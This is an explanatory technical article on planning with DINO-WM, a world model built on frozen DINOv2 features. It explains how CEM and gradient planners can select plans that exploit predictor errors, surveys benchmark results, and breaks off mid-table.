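# Planning against learned dynamics in frozen DINO feature spaces

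## How DINO-WM plans toward a goal image

A world model is a learned program that predicts how a scene will change if an agent, such as a robot, takes a given action. An agent can plan with a world model by running many possible sequences of actions through it, comparing the predicted outcomes, and carrying out the sequence whose outcome comes closest to what its user wants. *DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes such a model for agents that observe their surroundings through a camera. The user specifies the task with a picture of the desired result, and the system searches for actions whose predicted result resembles it.

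DINO-WM uses two neural networks. The first, DINOv2, is an image encoder with fixed weights that turns a picture into a grid of numbers describing its content. The second, the predictor, learns from recorded experience how those numbers change when the agent acts.

The design is appealing because one trained predictor can serve any goal that can be shown in an image. But the planner accepts any actions that make the predicted distance to the goal small, including actions that only seem to work because the predictor is wrong about them. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) compare such actions to an image that fools a classifier.

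### Three test tasks

Three simulated tasks recur in experiments on DINO-WM, and Zhou and colleagues released trained predictors for all of them.

In **Wall**, an agent moves through a two-dimensional floor plan with two rooms separated by a wall with one door. It starts in one room and has to reach a point in the other.

In PointMaze, the planner moves a ball through a maze by applying forces in two directions. The ball has inertia, so it keeps rolling after a push ends.

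**PushT** is the hardest of the three to predict. A circular pusher slides a T-shaped block across a table, and each action is a small two-dimensional displacement of the pusher's target position. The block doesn't move until the pusher touches it, and its motion then depends on where and at what angle they meet. Both the pusher and the block must end in the right place. *Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the official success rule as a joint position error of at most 20 units on a canvas 512 units wide.

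Zhou and colleagues trained the Wall and PointMaze predictors on about 2,000 trajectories each, generated from random actions. They trained the PushT predictor on 18,500 trajectories, made by replaying expert demonstrations with varying amounts of noise, so it is the only one of the three trained on purposeful behavior.

### The frozen encoder

In *DINOv2*, Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) aimed to produce general-purpose visual features, meaning descriptions of images that other systems can use without further training. They trained a billion-parameter network on a large curated image collection without human labels, then distilled it into a series of smaller networks.

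DINOv2 is a vision transformer. It cuts an image into small square patches, passes information between them over many layers, and outputs one vector of numbers for each patch, called a patch embedding. DINO-WM resizes each camera image to 196 by 196 pixels, which yields a 14 by 14 grid of patches. Each patch embedding has 384 numbers, so a single image becomes 75,264 numbers. DINOv2 also outputs one summary vector for the whole image, but this vector loses much of the information about where things are. Zhou and colleagues tried both, and planning with patch embeddings worked far better on Wall and PushT.

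DINO-WM keeps its encoder frozen, even though training it on the task at hand might fit that task better. Zhou and colleagues argue that perception is a general skill that benefits from internet-scale data, and that learning to see from scratch in every new environment is inefficient and often impossible. An encoder would learn little about vision from a few thousand trajectories of a dot in two rooms.

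Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) point out in *stable-worldmodel*, an open-source platform for testing world models, that freezing the encoder also prevents it from collapsing. If the encoder and predictor train together, and the only objective is to make the predictor's output match the encoder's, they can satisfy it perfectly but uselessly by mapping every image to the same vector and always predicting that vector. Systems that train both networks add extra terms to the objective to prevent this.

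When DINO-WM plans, a frozen encoder that was not trained on the task computes the features of the starting image and the goal image. The features of the predicted outcome come from the predictor, which can output any grid of 75,264 numbers. Its output can therefore match the goal features even when the actions being evaluated would lead somewhere else.

### The predictor and its training

The predictor is also a transformer, with six layers, 16 attention heads and about 19 million parameters. It takes in patch embeddings directly, so Zhou and colleagues removed the layer that normally splits an image into patches. The predictor uses a short history of frames and the actions taken to predict the full grid of patch embeddings for the next frame.

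The number of frames the predictor takes as input depends on the task. It uses one frame on Wall, where a single image shows everything relevant, and three on PushT and PointMaze. The predictor needs several frames to infer speed, because a still image of a rolling ball shows only its position. An attention mask restricts each frame to information from itself and earlier frames. Without the mask, the predictor could learn to copy the answer from later frames during training, but those frames do not exist at planning time.

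A small network maps each action to a vector of ten numbers. DINO-WM attaches this vector to each of the 196 patch vectors, so that information about the action is available everywhere in the grid. When the agent's own state, such as its position, is known, DINO-WM attaches this information, which roboticists call proprioception, in the same way.

On these tasks, Zhou and colleagues had the predictor skip ahead five frames at a time, because consecutive frames look nearly identical and a predictor could score well by repeating its input. Each prediction therefore covers a block of five environment actions, and five predictions in a row cover 25.

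For each predicted frame, the training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} = \big\| \, p_\theta\big(\mathrm{enc}(o_{t-H:t}),\ \phi(a_{t-H:t})\big) - \mathrm{enc}(o_{t+1}) \, \big\|^2 .$$

Here $o$ stands for images, $a$ for actions, and $H$ for the history length. The frozen encoder is $\mathrm{enc}$, the small action network is $\phi$, and the predictor is $p_\theta$, with adjustable weights $\theta$. The predictor uses the encoded recent frames to predict the features of the next frame. The loss is the squared difference between that prediction and the encoded features of the frame that came next in the recording. Training adjusts the predictor and the action network to reduce this loss over the recorded data.

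Two features of this loss matter for planning. First, it covers only recorded transitions, so it does not directly constrain the predictor's output for actions unlike those in the data. Second, during training the predictor always starts from the features of real frames, which is called teacher forcing. A planner needs predictions several steps ahead, so it must feed the predictor its own output. In this chain of predictions, called a rollout, an error in the first step becomes part of the input to the second.

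Zhou and colleagues also trained a decoder that turns predicted features back into pictures, so people can see what the model predicts. Planning does not use the decoder.

### The cost of a plan

To compare plans, the system needs a number for each. Let $z_g = \mathrm{enc}(o_g)$ be the features of the goal image and $\hat z_0 = \mathrm{enc}(o_0)$ those of the current image. The predictor rolls a candidate sequence of actions forward, $\hat z_t = p(\hat z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$, and the planning cost is the squared distance between the end of the rollout and the goal:

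$$\mathcal{C} = \| \hat z_T - z_g \|^2 .$$

DINO-WM plans without a learned reward. It compares predicted features with those of the goal image, so changing the task means changing the image. Many other world models learn to predict the reward for a particular task, which ties them to that task.

The formula weights every patch equally, so it includes everything visible in the image, whether or not it matters to the user. It also doesn't account for the path taken, so an indirect plan scores the same as a direct one if both reach the same final state.

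Working versions of the planner extend this formula. Jia and colleagues add a second term to the cost, the distance between the predicted and desired proprioception, with a weight of 0.1. The planner then needs the agent's goal position as well as a goal image, and the predictor must also predict proprioception accurately. *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (2026) sums the cost over all predicted steps, with each step weighted twice as much as the one before on Wall and half as much on PushT. These choices change which plans have the lowest cost, so results from different papers do not always concern the same objective.

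### Searching with the cross-entropy method

A five-block plan on PushT consists of 25 two-dimensional actions, or 50 numbers, so trying every combination is infeasible. DINO-WM's standard planner is the cross-entropy method (CEM), which starts with random guesses and concentrates later ones where the cost is low. The procedure below uses the released setting, as given by Tian and colleagues.

1. Encode the current image and the goal image.
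2. Draw 300 action sequences, each five blocks long, from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. At the start this distribution is broad, and the sequences are close to random.
3. Roll each sequence through the predictor and compute its cost.
4. Keep the 30 sequences with the lowest cost, the elites.
5. Move the center of the distribution to the average of the elites, and set its width to their spread.
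6. Return to step 2 with the new distribution. After 30 iterations, stop and return the center as the plan.

As the elites become more similar, the distribution narrows, and later iterations make finer adjustments within a small region. The method only compares costs, so it needs no information about how the predictor works inside.

A single plan takes 30 iterations of 300 sequences, or 9,000 rollouts. Each rollout takes five predictions, so the predictor produces 45,000 grids of features. The planner runs none of these candidate sequences in the real environment during the search. Zhou and colleagues reported that a search of 1,000 rollouts, a ninth as many, took 53 seconds on one GPU.

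The planner returns the average of the elites from the last round. Zhang and Li (2026) note in *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* that the planner never scores this average, because it is computed after the last samples are scored. Usually the elites are so alike by then that their average resembles all of them. But if half of them passed an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the average would run into it. Jia and colleagues therefore distinguish the final average from the best-scoring sequence in the last population.

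The search and the network vary between papers. Maes and colleagues count at least five recent papers that re-implemented CEM independently, with varying fidelity. Their platform uses the setting above. Jia and colleagues test a later DINO-WM checkpoint, trained as a baseline for another world model, JEPA-WM. It uses a grid of 16 by 16 patches, and its planner keeps ten elites and plans six blocks ahead, still with 9,000 rollouts per plan. Zhang and Li use checkpoints from the same release.

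### Averaging by cost and following the gradient

Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) is a close relative of CEM. It too samples sequences around a center and moves the center toward the cheap ones. The difference lies in how it treats the samples. CEM gives each elite an equal vote and discards the rest, while MPPI computes a weighted average, in which sequence $i$ with cost $C_i$ gets a weight proportional to

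$$\exp\!\left( -\frac{C_i - C_{\min}}{\lambda} \right).$$

$C_{\min}$ is the lowest cost in the batch, and $\lambda$, the temperature, sets how sharply the weights fall off as cost rises. With $\lambda = 0.1$, a sequence that costs 0.1 more than the lowest-cost sequence gets 37% of that sequence's weight, and one that costs 0.3 more gets 5%. A low temperature puts nearly all the weight on the few lowest-cost sequences. In the version Maes and colleagues describe, the sampling distribution keeps a fixed width, so the search does not narrow as it does in CEM.

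Gradient planning works differently. The predictor is a differentiable function, which means that one can calculate how the cost would respond to a tiny change in each action. The planner starts from some sequence and repeatedly nudges every action in the direction that lowers the cost:

$$a_t \leftarrow a_t - \eta \, \frac{\partial \mathcal{C}}{\partial a_t},$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The derivative passes backward through the whole rollout, from the last predicted frame to the first action. *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* describes DINO-WM's released gradient planner as taking 100 such steps with Adam, a standard optimizer, over a horizon of five predictions. When the agent plans again, the search starts from the previous plan.

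Gradient-based planning is in principle more efficient than sampling, because the gradient gives each update a direction. But Maes and colleagues explain that the gradients of learned models are often badly behaved over long rollouts, which can make updates unstable or leave the search stuck in a poor local minimum. Zhou and colleagues found that CEM performed clearly better in their tests. Both kinds of planner use only the predicted cost to choose actions.

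### Executing the plan, and planning again

Once the search has returned a plan, the agent can use it in one of two ways.

Open-loop execution carries out all 25 actions without new observations, so the predictor's errors go uncorrected. Although this is a harsh way to run a robot, it tests the planner informatively because the outcome depends on a single search.

The alternative is replanning, or model predictive control (MPC). The agent executes the first part of the plan, takes a new picture, encodes it, and searches again from there. Errors in the predicted position of the ball or the block no longer accumulate, because each new search starts from features of a real image. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, replanning raised the success rate on Wall from 0.74 to 0.96. Each search still relies on the same predictor, though, and replanning can only correct mistakes that can be undone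 in the remaining steps.

How often the agent replans varies widely between experiments that all report results "with replanning". In the tests of *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models*, the DINO-WM agent executes one block per plan and may replan up to 30 times. Maes and colleagues execute all five blocks of a plan and allow 50 environment steps in total, enough for exactly two plans. According to Tian and colleagues, DINO-WM's released protocol for Wall does not limit the number of plans but stops each search after 10 iterations instead of 30.

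### From start image to executed action on Wall

Suppose the agent stands in the left room and the goal image shows it in the right room. The encoder turns the current image and the goal image into grids of features, $z_0$ and $z_g$. The grids differ mainly around the agent's current and goal positions, since the wall and the door are in the same place in both images.

CEM first draws 300 random action sequences. Most keep the agent in the left room, so their predicted final grids match the goal image poorly. A few move the agent toward the door. Their predicted outcomes are closer to the goal image, so they rank among the 30 elites, and CEM draws the next 300 samples around those elites. Over the following iterations, the predicted endpoint moves through the door and approaches the goal. After iteration 30, the planner returns the average of the last elites, a sequence of 25 moves in five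 blocks.

The agent now executes these moves in the simulator, which stops it at the wall whatever the predictor's output may have been. The simulator renders the final scene, and the encoder turns that picture into features as well. The plan $a$ now has two costs:

$$\hat c(a) = \| \hat z_5(a) - z_g \|^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad c(a) = \| z_5(a) - z_g \|^2 .$$

The **predicted cost** uses the features $\hat z_5$ that the predictor gave for the end of the plan. The **true cost** uses the features $z_5$ of the image that the agent reached. Both use the same encoder and goal, so any gap between them comes from the predictor. The planner has access only to the predicted cost, but an experimenter with a simulator can compute the true cost.

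A plan can have a low true cost and still fail, because the simulator judges success by positions, such as the distance between the agent and its goal. Two scenes can be close in features while the agent is just outside the permitted distance. Zhang and Li avoid this problem by defining "true cost" as the final distance divided by the permitted distance, so their figures are on a different scale from those of Tian and colleagues.

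Tian and colleagues call a plan **genuine** if executing it reaches the goal, and **adversarial** if the model predicts that it will reach the goal but executing it does not. The term "adversarial" comes from research on image classifiers, where an adversarial example is an input that someone has optimized until the classifier gives a confident wrong answer. They illustrate this with a mosaic of colored blocks that a classifier labels a tabby cat with probability 0.99. In planning, the actions correspond to the image and the goal to the label. The planner's ordinary search does the optimizing, so an adversarial plan can arise without anyone intending harm.

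A plan can also fail without being adversarial. If CEM never samples a route through the door, it may return a plan whose predicted endpoint is still in the left room. In that case the prediction is correct and the predicted cost is high, so the fault lies with the search. Telling the two failures apart takes some care, because the predicted cost never falls exactly to zero and no natural threshold separates predicted success from predicted failure. Tian and colleagues avoid needing a threshold by comparing plans from a single search. If a plan from an earlier iteration reaches the goal and a later one fails despite its lower predicted cost, the predictor has ranked a failure above a success.

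On one Wall problem, CEM's plan after 10 iterations took the agent to its goal. The predicted cost kept falling as the search continued. After 30 iterations, the model still predicted that the agent would reach the goal, but executing the plan left the agent on the wrong side of the wall. The search had replaced a working plan with an adversarial one, as it did on about half of the Wall problems it had solved at some iteration.

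## Why search selects prediction errors

On the Wall problem above, CEM gave up a working plan for a failing one because the failing plan had the lower predicted cost. This can happen even when the search works as intended. To see why, write the predicted cost of a plan $a$ as

$$\hat c(a) = c(a) - \varepsilon(a),$$

where $c(a)$ is the true cost. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CriticJEPA*, call $\varepsilon(a)$ the plan's **optimism**. It measures how much closer to the goal the plan ends in the model's prediction than in reality. A plan with negative optimism turns out better than the model predicts.

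A plan can therefore have a low predicted cost $\hat c$ because it is good or because the predictor underestimates its cost. A plan with an accurately predicted cost of 0.2 ties with one whose true cost of 1.0 is underestimated by 0.8. The planner compares plans only by $\hat c$, so it cannot prefer the first.

### The optimizer's curse

When several options are compared, the one with the highest estimated value tends to be overestimated, even if every estimate is right on average. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in decision analysis, where an analyst estimates the value of each alternative and recommends the one with the highest estimate.

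*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reprints their simplest example, in which three alternatives are all worth zero. The analyst's estimates have independent Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of one. Each estimate averages zero, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so an analyst who picks the alternative with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed by that amount. With ten alternatives, the expected disappointment is 1.54.

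Let $i^*$ be the alternative with the highest estimate and $i'$ the one with the highest true value. The estimate for $i^*$ is at least as high as the estimate for $i'$, and its true value is no higher, so $i^*$ is overestimated by at least as much as $i'$. The overestimate of $i'$ averages zero because the errors don't affect which alternative is truly best. The overestimate of the chosen alternative, $i^*$, therefore averages zero or more.

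The effect weakens as the alternatives' true values move further apart. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) considers three alternatives whose true values are spaced $\Delta$ apart. Increasing $\Delta$ from 1 to 3 reduces the expected disappointment from 0.54 to 0.07, and the analyst picks the best alternative 98% of the time instead of 73%.

An alternative can turn out worse than predicted without having been a bad choice. If all three alternatives are worth zero, the analyst loses nothing by picking any of them. A planner risks choosing badly when its candidates' true values differ enough for the choice to matter, but their prediction errors differ more.

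### A worked example with 300 candidates

Suppose a planner compares 300 plans, as CEM does in each iteration. Assume that the plans' true costs are independent Gaussian draws with standard deviation $\tau$, and that each plan's optimism is an independent Gaussian draw with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. The predictor is then right on average, and a plan's optimism is independent of its true cost.

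The predicted costs have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \tau^2}$. The lowest of 300 Gaussian draws lies on average 2.88 standard deviations below the mean, so the winning plan looks better than the average candidate by $2.88\sqrt{\sigma^2+\tau^2}$. Part of this apparent gain is real and the rest is optimism. Each part contributes in proportion to its variance, so the expected share of optimism is

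$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + \tau^2}.$$

In the table, $\sigma$ stays at 0.5 while the spread of true costs shrinks, as it does when a search narrows around similar plans. The last column gives the gain from picking the candidate with the lowest true cost.

| Spread of true costs $\tau$ | Apparent gain | Real gain | Optimism | Share of optimism | Best possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 0.6 | 20% | 2.9 |
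| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 50% | 1.4 |
| 0.25 | 1.6 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 80% | 0.7 |

When the candidates differ widely, the planner gets most of the available improvement. In the last row, it gets less than half, and four fifths of the apparent gain is prediction error, even though the predictor is equally accurate in all three rows.

The same shares apply to CEM's 30 elites and to larger populations. Increasing the number of candidates from 300 to 9,000 moves the expected winner from 2.9 to 3.8 standard deviations below the mean, which increases the real gain and the optimism by the same factor.

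$\sigma$ need not stay fixed in a real search. It should measure only the differences between candidates' errors, because an error they all share doesn't affect their ranking. Similar plans tend to have similar errors, so $\sigma$ also tends to shrink as the search narrows. The share of optimism rises only if the true costs converge faster than the errors do, as Tian and colleagues observed on Wall between the 10th and 20th iterations.

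Jia and colleagues prove a more general result, assuming that the errors have mean zero, have tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, and are independent of the true costs, and that the set of $N$ candidates was fixed without regard to the errors. The chosen plan's expected true cost then exceeds that of the best candidate by at most $2\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$. For 300 candidates and $\sigma = 0.5$ this bound is 3.4, while the loss in the last row of the table is only 0.4. The bound is loose here, but it shows that choosing among many candidates is safe when the errors are small compared with the differences in true cost between candidates.

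CEM violates the assumption of a fixed candidate set because it draws each population around plans that earlier errors helped to select. If neighboring plans share errors, overly optimistic predictions for one round's elites carry over to the next round's candidates. Jia and colleagues therefore treat their results as predictions to test on CEM, not as guarantees.

The independence assumption matters even more. Under it, the plan with the lowest predicted cost is better on average than a random candidate, however large the errors. A search dominated by such errors could still drift away from a good plan by chance. It would go wrong far more reliably if predictions were most optimistic for actions that fail, but the assumption rules that out.

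### Following the gradient

Gradient planning changes one plan step by step instead of choosing from a population. Liu and colleagues differentiate the split of predicted cost to get the direction in which the planner moves:

$$-\nabla_a \hat c(a) = -\nabla_a c(a) + \nabla_a \varepsilon(a).$$

The first term on the right lowers the true cost. The second raises the optimism. A small step of size $\eta$ changes the true cost by about

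$$-\eta\left(\|\nabla c\|^2 - \nabla c \cdot \nabla \varepsilon\right),$$

so the plan gets worse whenever $\nabla c \cdot \nabla \varepsilon$ exceeds $\|\nabla c\|^2$. This happens if optimism rises steeply in a direction that also raises the true cost. The search comes to rest where the two gradients are equal. Unless both are zero there, a different small change to the actions would still improve the real outcome.

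A predictor can rank plans well and still give a planner poor gradients. Suppose a single action $a$ has true cost $a^2$ and optimism $0.01\sin(100a)$. The error never exceeds 0.01, so the model correctly orders any two actions whose true costs differ by more than 0.02. But the slope of the error varies between $-1$ and $1$, while the slope of the true cost is $2a$, so the error can be steeper than the true cost when $|a| < 0.5$. A planner that follows the gradient soon gets stuck in one of the local minima that the error creates.

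Liu and colleagues measured the two parts separately on AntMaze, a simulated navigation task. Their world model uses its own encoder instead of DINO and has three levels, with the upper levels setting subgoals for the lower ones. From 720 saved simulator states, they ran the gradient planner for up to 90 steps and executed the plan at several points during the search. The true error fell from 25.3 to 23.0 in the first 10 steps. It was 22.8 after 30 steps and 23.4 after 90, while the predicted error kept falling. Optimism rose from 8.6 to 16.7 over the 90 steps.

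At each of 300 states, a second test compared eight plans from gradient search with eight action sequences from the training data. Average optimism was 17.4 for the searched plans and 1.9 for the recorded sequences. The model picked the best recorded sequence 27% of the time, about twice the 12.5% expected by chance. Among the searched plans, it did no better than chance, at 12.0%. The predictor was the same in both cases, so its usefulness for choosing depended on where the candidates came from. The comparison shows the effect of search on a learned model in general, but doesn't establish how large that effect is for DINO features.

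### What a frozen encoder prevents

Freezing the encoder rules out collapse, which would make every plan look perfect, and also keeps the features of a given goal image fixed. If the encoder trained along with the predictor, each update could move those features and change which scenes lie close to the goal. With a frozen encoder, the true cost of a plan depends only on the environment, the encoder and the goal, so training the predictor can change the planner's ranking only through $\varepsilon$.

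Freezing the features does not limit $\varepsilon$ itself, which can be large for actions unlike those in the recordings. Parthasarathy, Kalra and colleagues (2025) argue in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* that optimization often leads to such actions, which take the model into parts of feature space that it rarely or never encountered in training.

A low average loss offers little protection because search favors sequences with low predicted cost, including those whose cost the model underestimates. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) points out that any optimizer can cause this problem if it concentrates on errors that are rare in the data. Suppose the model greatly underestimates the cost of one action sequence in a thousand. These errors would barely change the average loss on recorded data. But a search that scored 9,000 sequences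 would include about nine of these even if it sampled at random, and CEM then samples around the sequences that scored best.

A large prediction error can also be harmless. In *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?*, Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) separate the error in the predicted features into a part common to all candidate plans and a part specific to each. The common part has the same effect as shifting the goal in feature space, so it can reorder the candidates only if the shift is comparable to their distance from the goal. The specific part can reverse the order of two plans directly.

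From this they derive the **decision-relevant residual**, which measures the errors that can affect a choice. It is the largest error that remains after they rescale and shift the predicted costs of all candidates to fit the true costs as closely as possible. Neither operation changes which plan ranks first. The true cost of the chosen plan exceeds the lowest true cost among the candidates by at most twice this residual.

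Further training cut prediction error by 23% both for DINO-WM on PushT and for LeWorldModel, which learns its own encoder, on a task in which a robot arm moves a cube. On PushT, this closed half the gap between plans chosen using the model's predictions and plans chosen using the true outcomes. On the cube task, the choices did not improve. Across 18 such combinations of model, task and training recipe, Lu and colleagues found that better choices correlated more strongly with a fall in the decision-relevant residual (rank correlation 0.82) than with a fall in prediction error (0.61).

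### A wrong prediction or a misleading distance

A plan can also fail when the model predicts its outcome correctly. Suppose the goal on Wall lies just beyond the wall, and a plan leaves the agent pressed against the near side. The final image and the goal image differ only in a small area, so their DINO features might be close. The predicted cost and the true cost would both be low, and optimism would be near zero, but the agent would be in the wrong room. The failure would come from using feature distance to measure success at the task.

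Optimistic predictions and misleading feature distances need different fixes. More training data for the predictor can reduce the optimism, but it doesn't change the distance a frozen encoder assigns to two real images. If that distance is misleading, the planner needs a different encoder or cost function.

An experimenter with a simulator can tell them apart by restoring one starting state and executing several plans from it. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (2026) calls these same-start branches. Because the plans start with the same hidden speeds and points of contact as well as the same image, any difference in outcome comes from the actions. The experimenter can then rank the plans by predicted features, by the features of the images they reached, and by their physical results.

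Lu and colleagues compared 128 candidates from CEM's final population at each state. They call a choice near-optimal if its physical error exceeds the best candidate's by no more than a quarter of the task's success radius. When the model's choice was worse than that, they checked whether using the features of the real outcomes would have led to a near-optimal choice. If so, they counted it as a prediction failure, and otherwise as a failure of the feature distance. Across DINO-WM and LeWorldModel, prediction failures occurred at 28% to 94% of states, depending on the task, and distance failures at 0% to 20%.

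These figures count plans that were worse than the best candidate, some of which may still have reached the goal. The method also attributes a poor choice to feature distance whenever the real outcomes would have led to a poor choice too, even if the prediction was also wrong, so it tends to understate prediction errors.

Jia and colleagues found a sharper contrast on Metaworld, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. They measured how often the cost ranks a successful plan ahead of a failed one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The cost scored 0.94 when computed from the image that the arm reached, but 0.54 when computed from the model's prediction of that image. In one of their examples, the model predicts that the arm will open a door, but the door stops halfway. The cost includes a small term for the arm's own position, so the 0.94 is not due to DINO features alone. Still, the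 poor ranking on these short tasks came from the predictions rather than the distance.

### Earlier work on learned dynamics

Henaff, Whitney and LeCun raised this concern before DINO-WM in *Model-Based Planning with Discrete and Continuous Actions* (2017), where they used gradient planning to move an agent through small grid mazes. The agent had four possible moves, each encoded as a one-hot vector. When the model was trained only on these vectors, the planner found mixtures of moves unlike any training input, and the model predicted wrongly high rewards for them. Henaff and colleagues compared this to adversarial examples in image recognition.

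Adding random noise to the actions during training raised accuracy from 25.6% to 94.0% on 8-by-8 mazes and from 7.8% to 66.4% on 16-by-16 mazes. Noise also makes the predicted cost smoother and easier to descend, so removing false rewards may account for only part of the gain.

In *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders*, Boney, Di Palo and colleagues (2019) described planning as an agent's attack on its own model. In one example, they trained a network on about half a million steps of normal operation of a simulated chemical reactor with three valves, then optimized a 300-step plan by gradient descent. The plan switched the valves abruptly, and when they executed it, the reactor deviated from the prediction and exceeded its pressure limit.

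Their other experiments show that planners do not always exploit a learned model. On Cartpole, where a planner balances a pole with one control, the model became accurate after a few episodes and the planner did not exploit it. On Half-cheetah, a running robot with six joints, gradient planning exploited the model easily and CEM did so to a lesser degree. Boney and colleagues suggest that a more efficient optimizer is more likely to exploit the model. But the size of the action space cannot fully explain the exploitation, because the reactor had only three controls and plenty of training data.

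All these models worked with low-dimensional measurements or small grids, and none used features from a large pretrained encoder. The argument about optimism still applies to DINO-WM, since it requires only a search and an imperfect predictor. It doesn't establish how often the search will end in an adversarial plan, which depends on how much the errors vary among the plans being compared, whether the errors tend to make failing plans score better, and how long the search continues after the real differences between plans have become small. Tian and colleagues tested thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner by executing the current plan after every iteration. Depending on the combination, the final plan failed on between 0% and 68% of the problems that the planner had solved at some point in its search.

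## Benchmark success rates and robot trials

Most published results on DINO-WM are success rates, the share of test problems in which the agent reaches its goal. If the agent succeeds on 90% of problems, adversarial plans caused it to fail on at most 10%. The success rate doesn't show how many of the failures came from adversarial plans, or how often the agent recovered after following one.

### DINO-WM's original scores

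In 2024, Zhou and colleagues tested DINO-WM on six simulated tasks. Four were PointMaze, Wall, PushT and Reach. In Reach, a two-joint arm has to match a target pose along its whole length. In the other two tasks, a robot arm rearranges a rope or about a hundred loose particles. For each of the first four tasks, they sampled 50 pairs of start and goal states, and DINO-WM with replanning had success rates of 0.98 on PointMaze, 0.96 on Wall, 0.92 on Reach and 0.90 on PushT. For the rope and particle tasks, they tested ten problems each and measured the remaining distance to the target shape instead of a success rate.

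DreamerV3, a world model that normally learns from rewards, scored 1.00 on PointMaze and Wall but 0.64 on Reach and 0.30 on PushT. Zhou and colleagues trained it without rewards to match DINO-WM's setting, so these are not DreamerV3's best results.

Fifty problems give a rough estimate. A score of 0.90 means 45 successes, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.79 to 0.96.

Zhou and colleagues also compared ways of planning with the same models:

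| Planner | PointMaze | PushT | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEM, open-loop | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| CEM with replanning | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Gradient descent, open-loop | 0.22 | 0.28 | not reported |

If each score covers 50 problems, replanning cut failures from 10 to 1 on PointMaze and from 13 to 2 on Wall, but only from 7 to 5 on PushT. An agent that stops in the wrong place on Wall can usually keep moving, but a bad push on PushT moves the block, and the pusher may have to go around to the other side to correct it.

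The open-loop scores imply that between 14% and 26% of CEM's plans failed, for whatever reason. A search that always ran to the end might fail more often, because Zhou and colleagues describe CEM as repeating until it succeeds or reaches a fixed number of iterations. If CEM checks for success by running the current plan in the simulator, it stops at working plans that further search might have replaced with adversarial ones.

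Gradient descent did much worse than CEM with the same predictor. It may have followed the predictor's errors or stopped in a local minimum where the model correctly predicted failure. Later work improved gradient planning considerably by retraining the predictor.

### Better features and more data

To test how much the encoder matters, Zhou and colleagues replaced DINOv2's patch embeddings with three alternatives that each summarize the whole image in one vector. One was DINOv2's own summary vector. The others came from R3M, a network pretrained on videos of people handling objects, and from a ResNet-18 trained to classify photographs.

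| Features | PointMaze | Wall | Reach | PushT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 patch embeddings | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| DINOv2 summary vector | 0.96 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| R3M | 0.94 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.98 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.20 |

Patch embeddings may make motion easier to predict, which would leave fewer prediction errors for the search to exploit. But the higher scores could also come entirely from a change in the planning objective, because the search minimizes a distance between images and a new encoder changes that distance.

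The results on Wall show how hard these explanations are to separate. Zhou and colleagues decoded the predicted features into images and compared them with the real frames using LPIPS, a measure of perceptual difference (lower is better). The ResNet model's error was 0.002, close to the patch model's 0.0016, but the ResNet model solved only 12% of the problems, while the patch model solved 96%. The R3M model had four times the ResNet model's image error but solved nearly three times as many problems. The ResNet vector may barely change when the agent moves, which would make feature distance a poor guide to the goal. Or the ResNet model's predictor may have been accurate on ordinary actions and wrong on the ones the search chose.

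A second experiment varied the amount of training data on PushT:

| Training trajectories | Success rate | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.08 | 0.056 |
| 1,000 | 0.48 | 0.013 |
| 5,000 | 0.72 | 0.007 |
| 10,000 | 0.88 | 0.006 |
| 18,500 | 0.92 | 0.005 |

When the training set grew from 5,000 to 18,500 trajectories, success rose by 20 percentage points, while the predicted images hardly improved. The extra data could have removed rare, large errors that the search would otherwise find. It could also have made contact slightly more precise, which would matter because a pusher that is slightly off target misses the block. Telling these explanations apart would require comparing the predicted and true values of the planning objective for the plans that failed.

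The same low score can have different causes. When Zhou and colleagues trained the PushT predictor without its attention mask, success fell from 0.92 to 0.08, the same score as when it was trained on only 200 trajectories. The predictor without the mask had plenty of data, but it had learned to copy from later frames. It would make wrong predictions even for ordinary actions, without a search that favored actions it predicted badly.

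### Newer encoders and a wider comparison of planners

In *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?* (2025, last revised May 2026), Terver, Yang and colleagues started from DINO-WM and changed its parts one at a time. They call their models JEPA-WMs.

Terver and colleagues trained predictors on four families of frozen encoder: DINOv2, its successor DINOv3, and the video encoders V-JEPA and V-JEPA 2. At equal size, the DINO encoders led to clearly better planning. DINOv3 beat DINOv2 only on photorealistic scenes. They suggest that DINO features separate objects more sharply, so a moving object changes only a few patches and its motion is easier to learn. *DUET-DINO* (2026), which plans robot manipulation from two camera views, also reports better results with DINOv3 than with V-JEPA 2. For one reaching motion it analyzed, the DINOv3 predictions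 followed the timing of the real changes but generally overestimated their size.

A larger encoder did not help in simulation. On a Metaworld task, relative differences in distance to the goal were about ten times smaller in a large encoder's features than in a small one's. This makes nearby states harder for the planner to distinguish, however accurate the predictor is.

For simulated tasks, Terver and colleagues recommend the small DINOv2 encoder with proprioception, a predictor that receives the action at every layer, and training on two-step rollouts. The table gives success rates in percent for this model and for a DINO-WM model they trained themselves. In the Metaworld tasks Reach and Reach-Wall, a robot arm moves to a target, and in Reach-Wall it must go around a wall. NeverGrad is a library of optimizers, which here selected a sampling method that is related to CEM but narrows its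 search more slowly.

| Model and planner | PointMaze | Wall | PushT | Reach | Reach-Wall |
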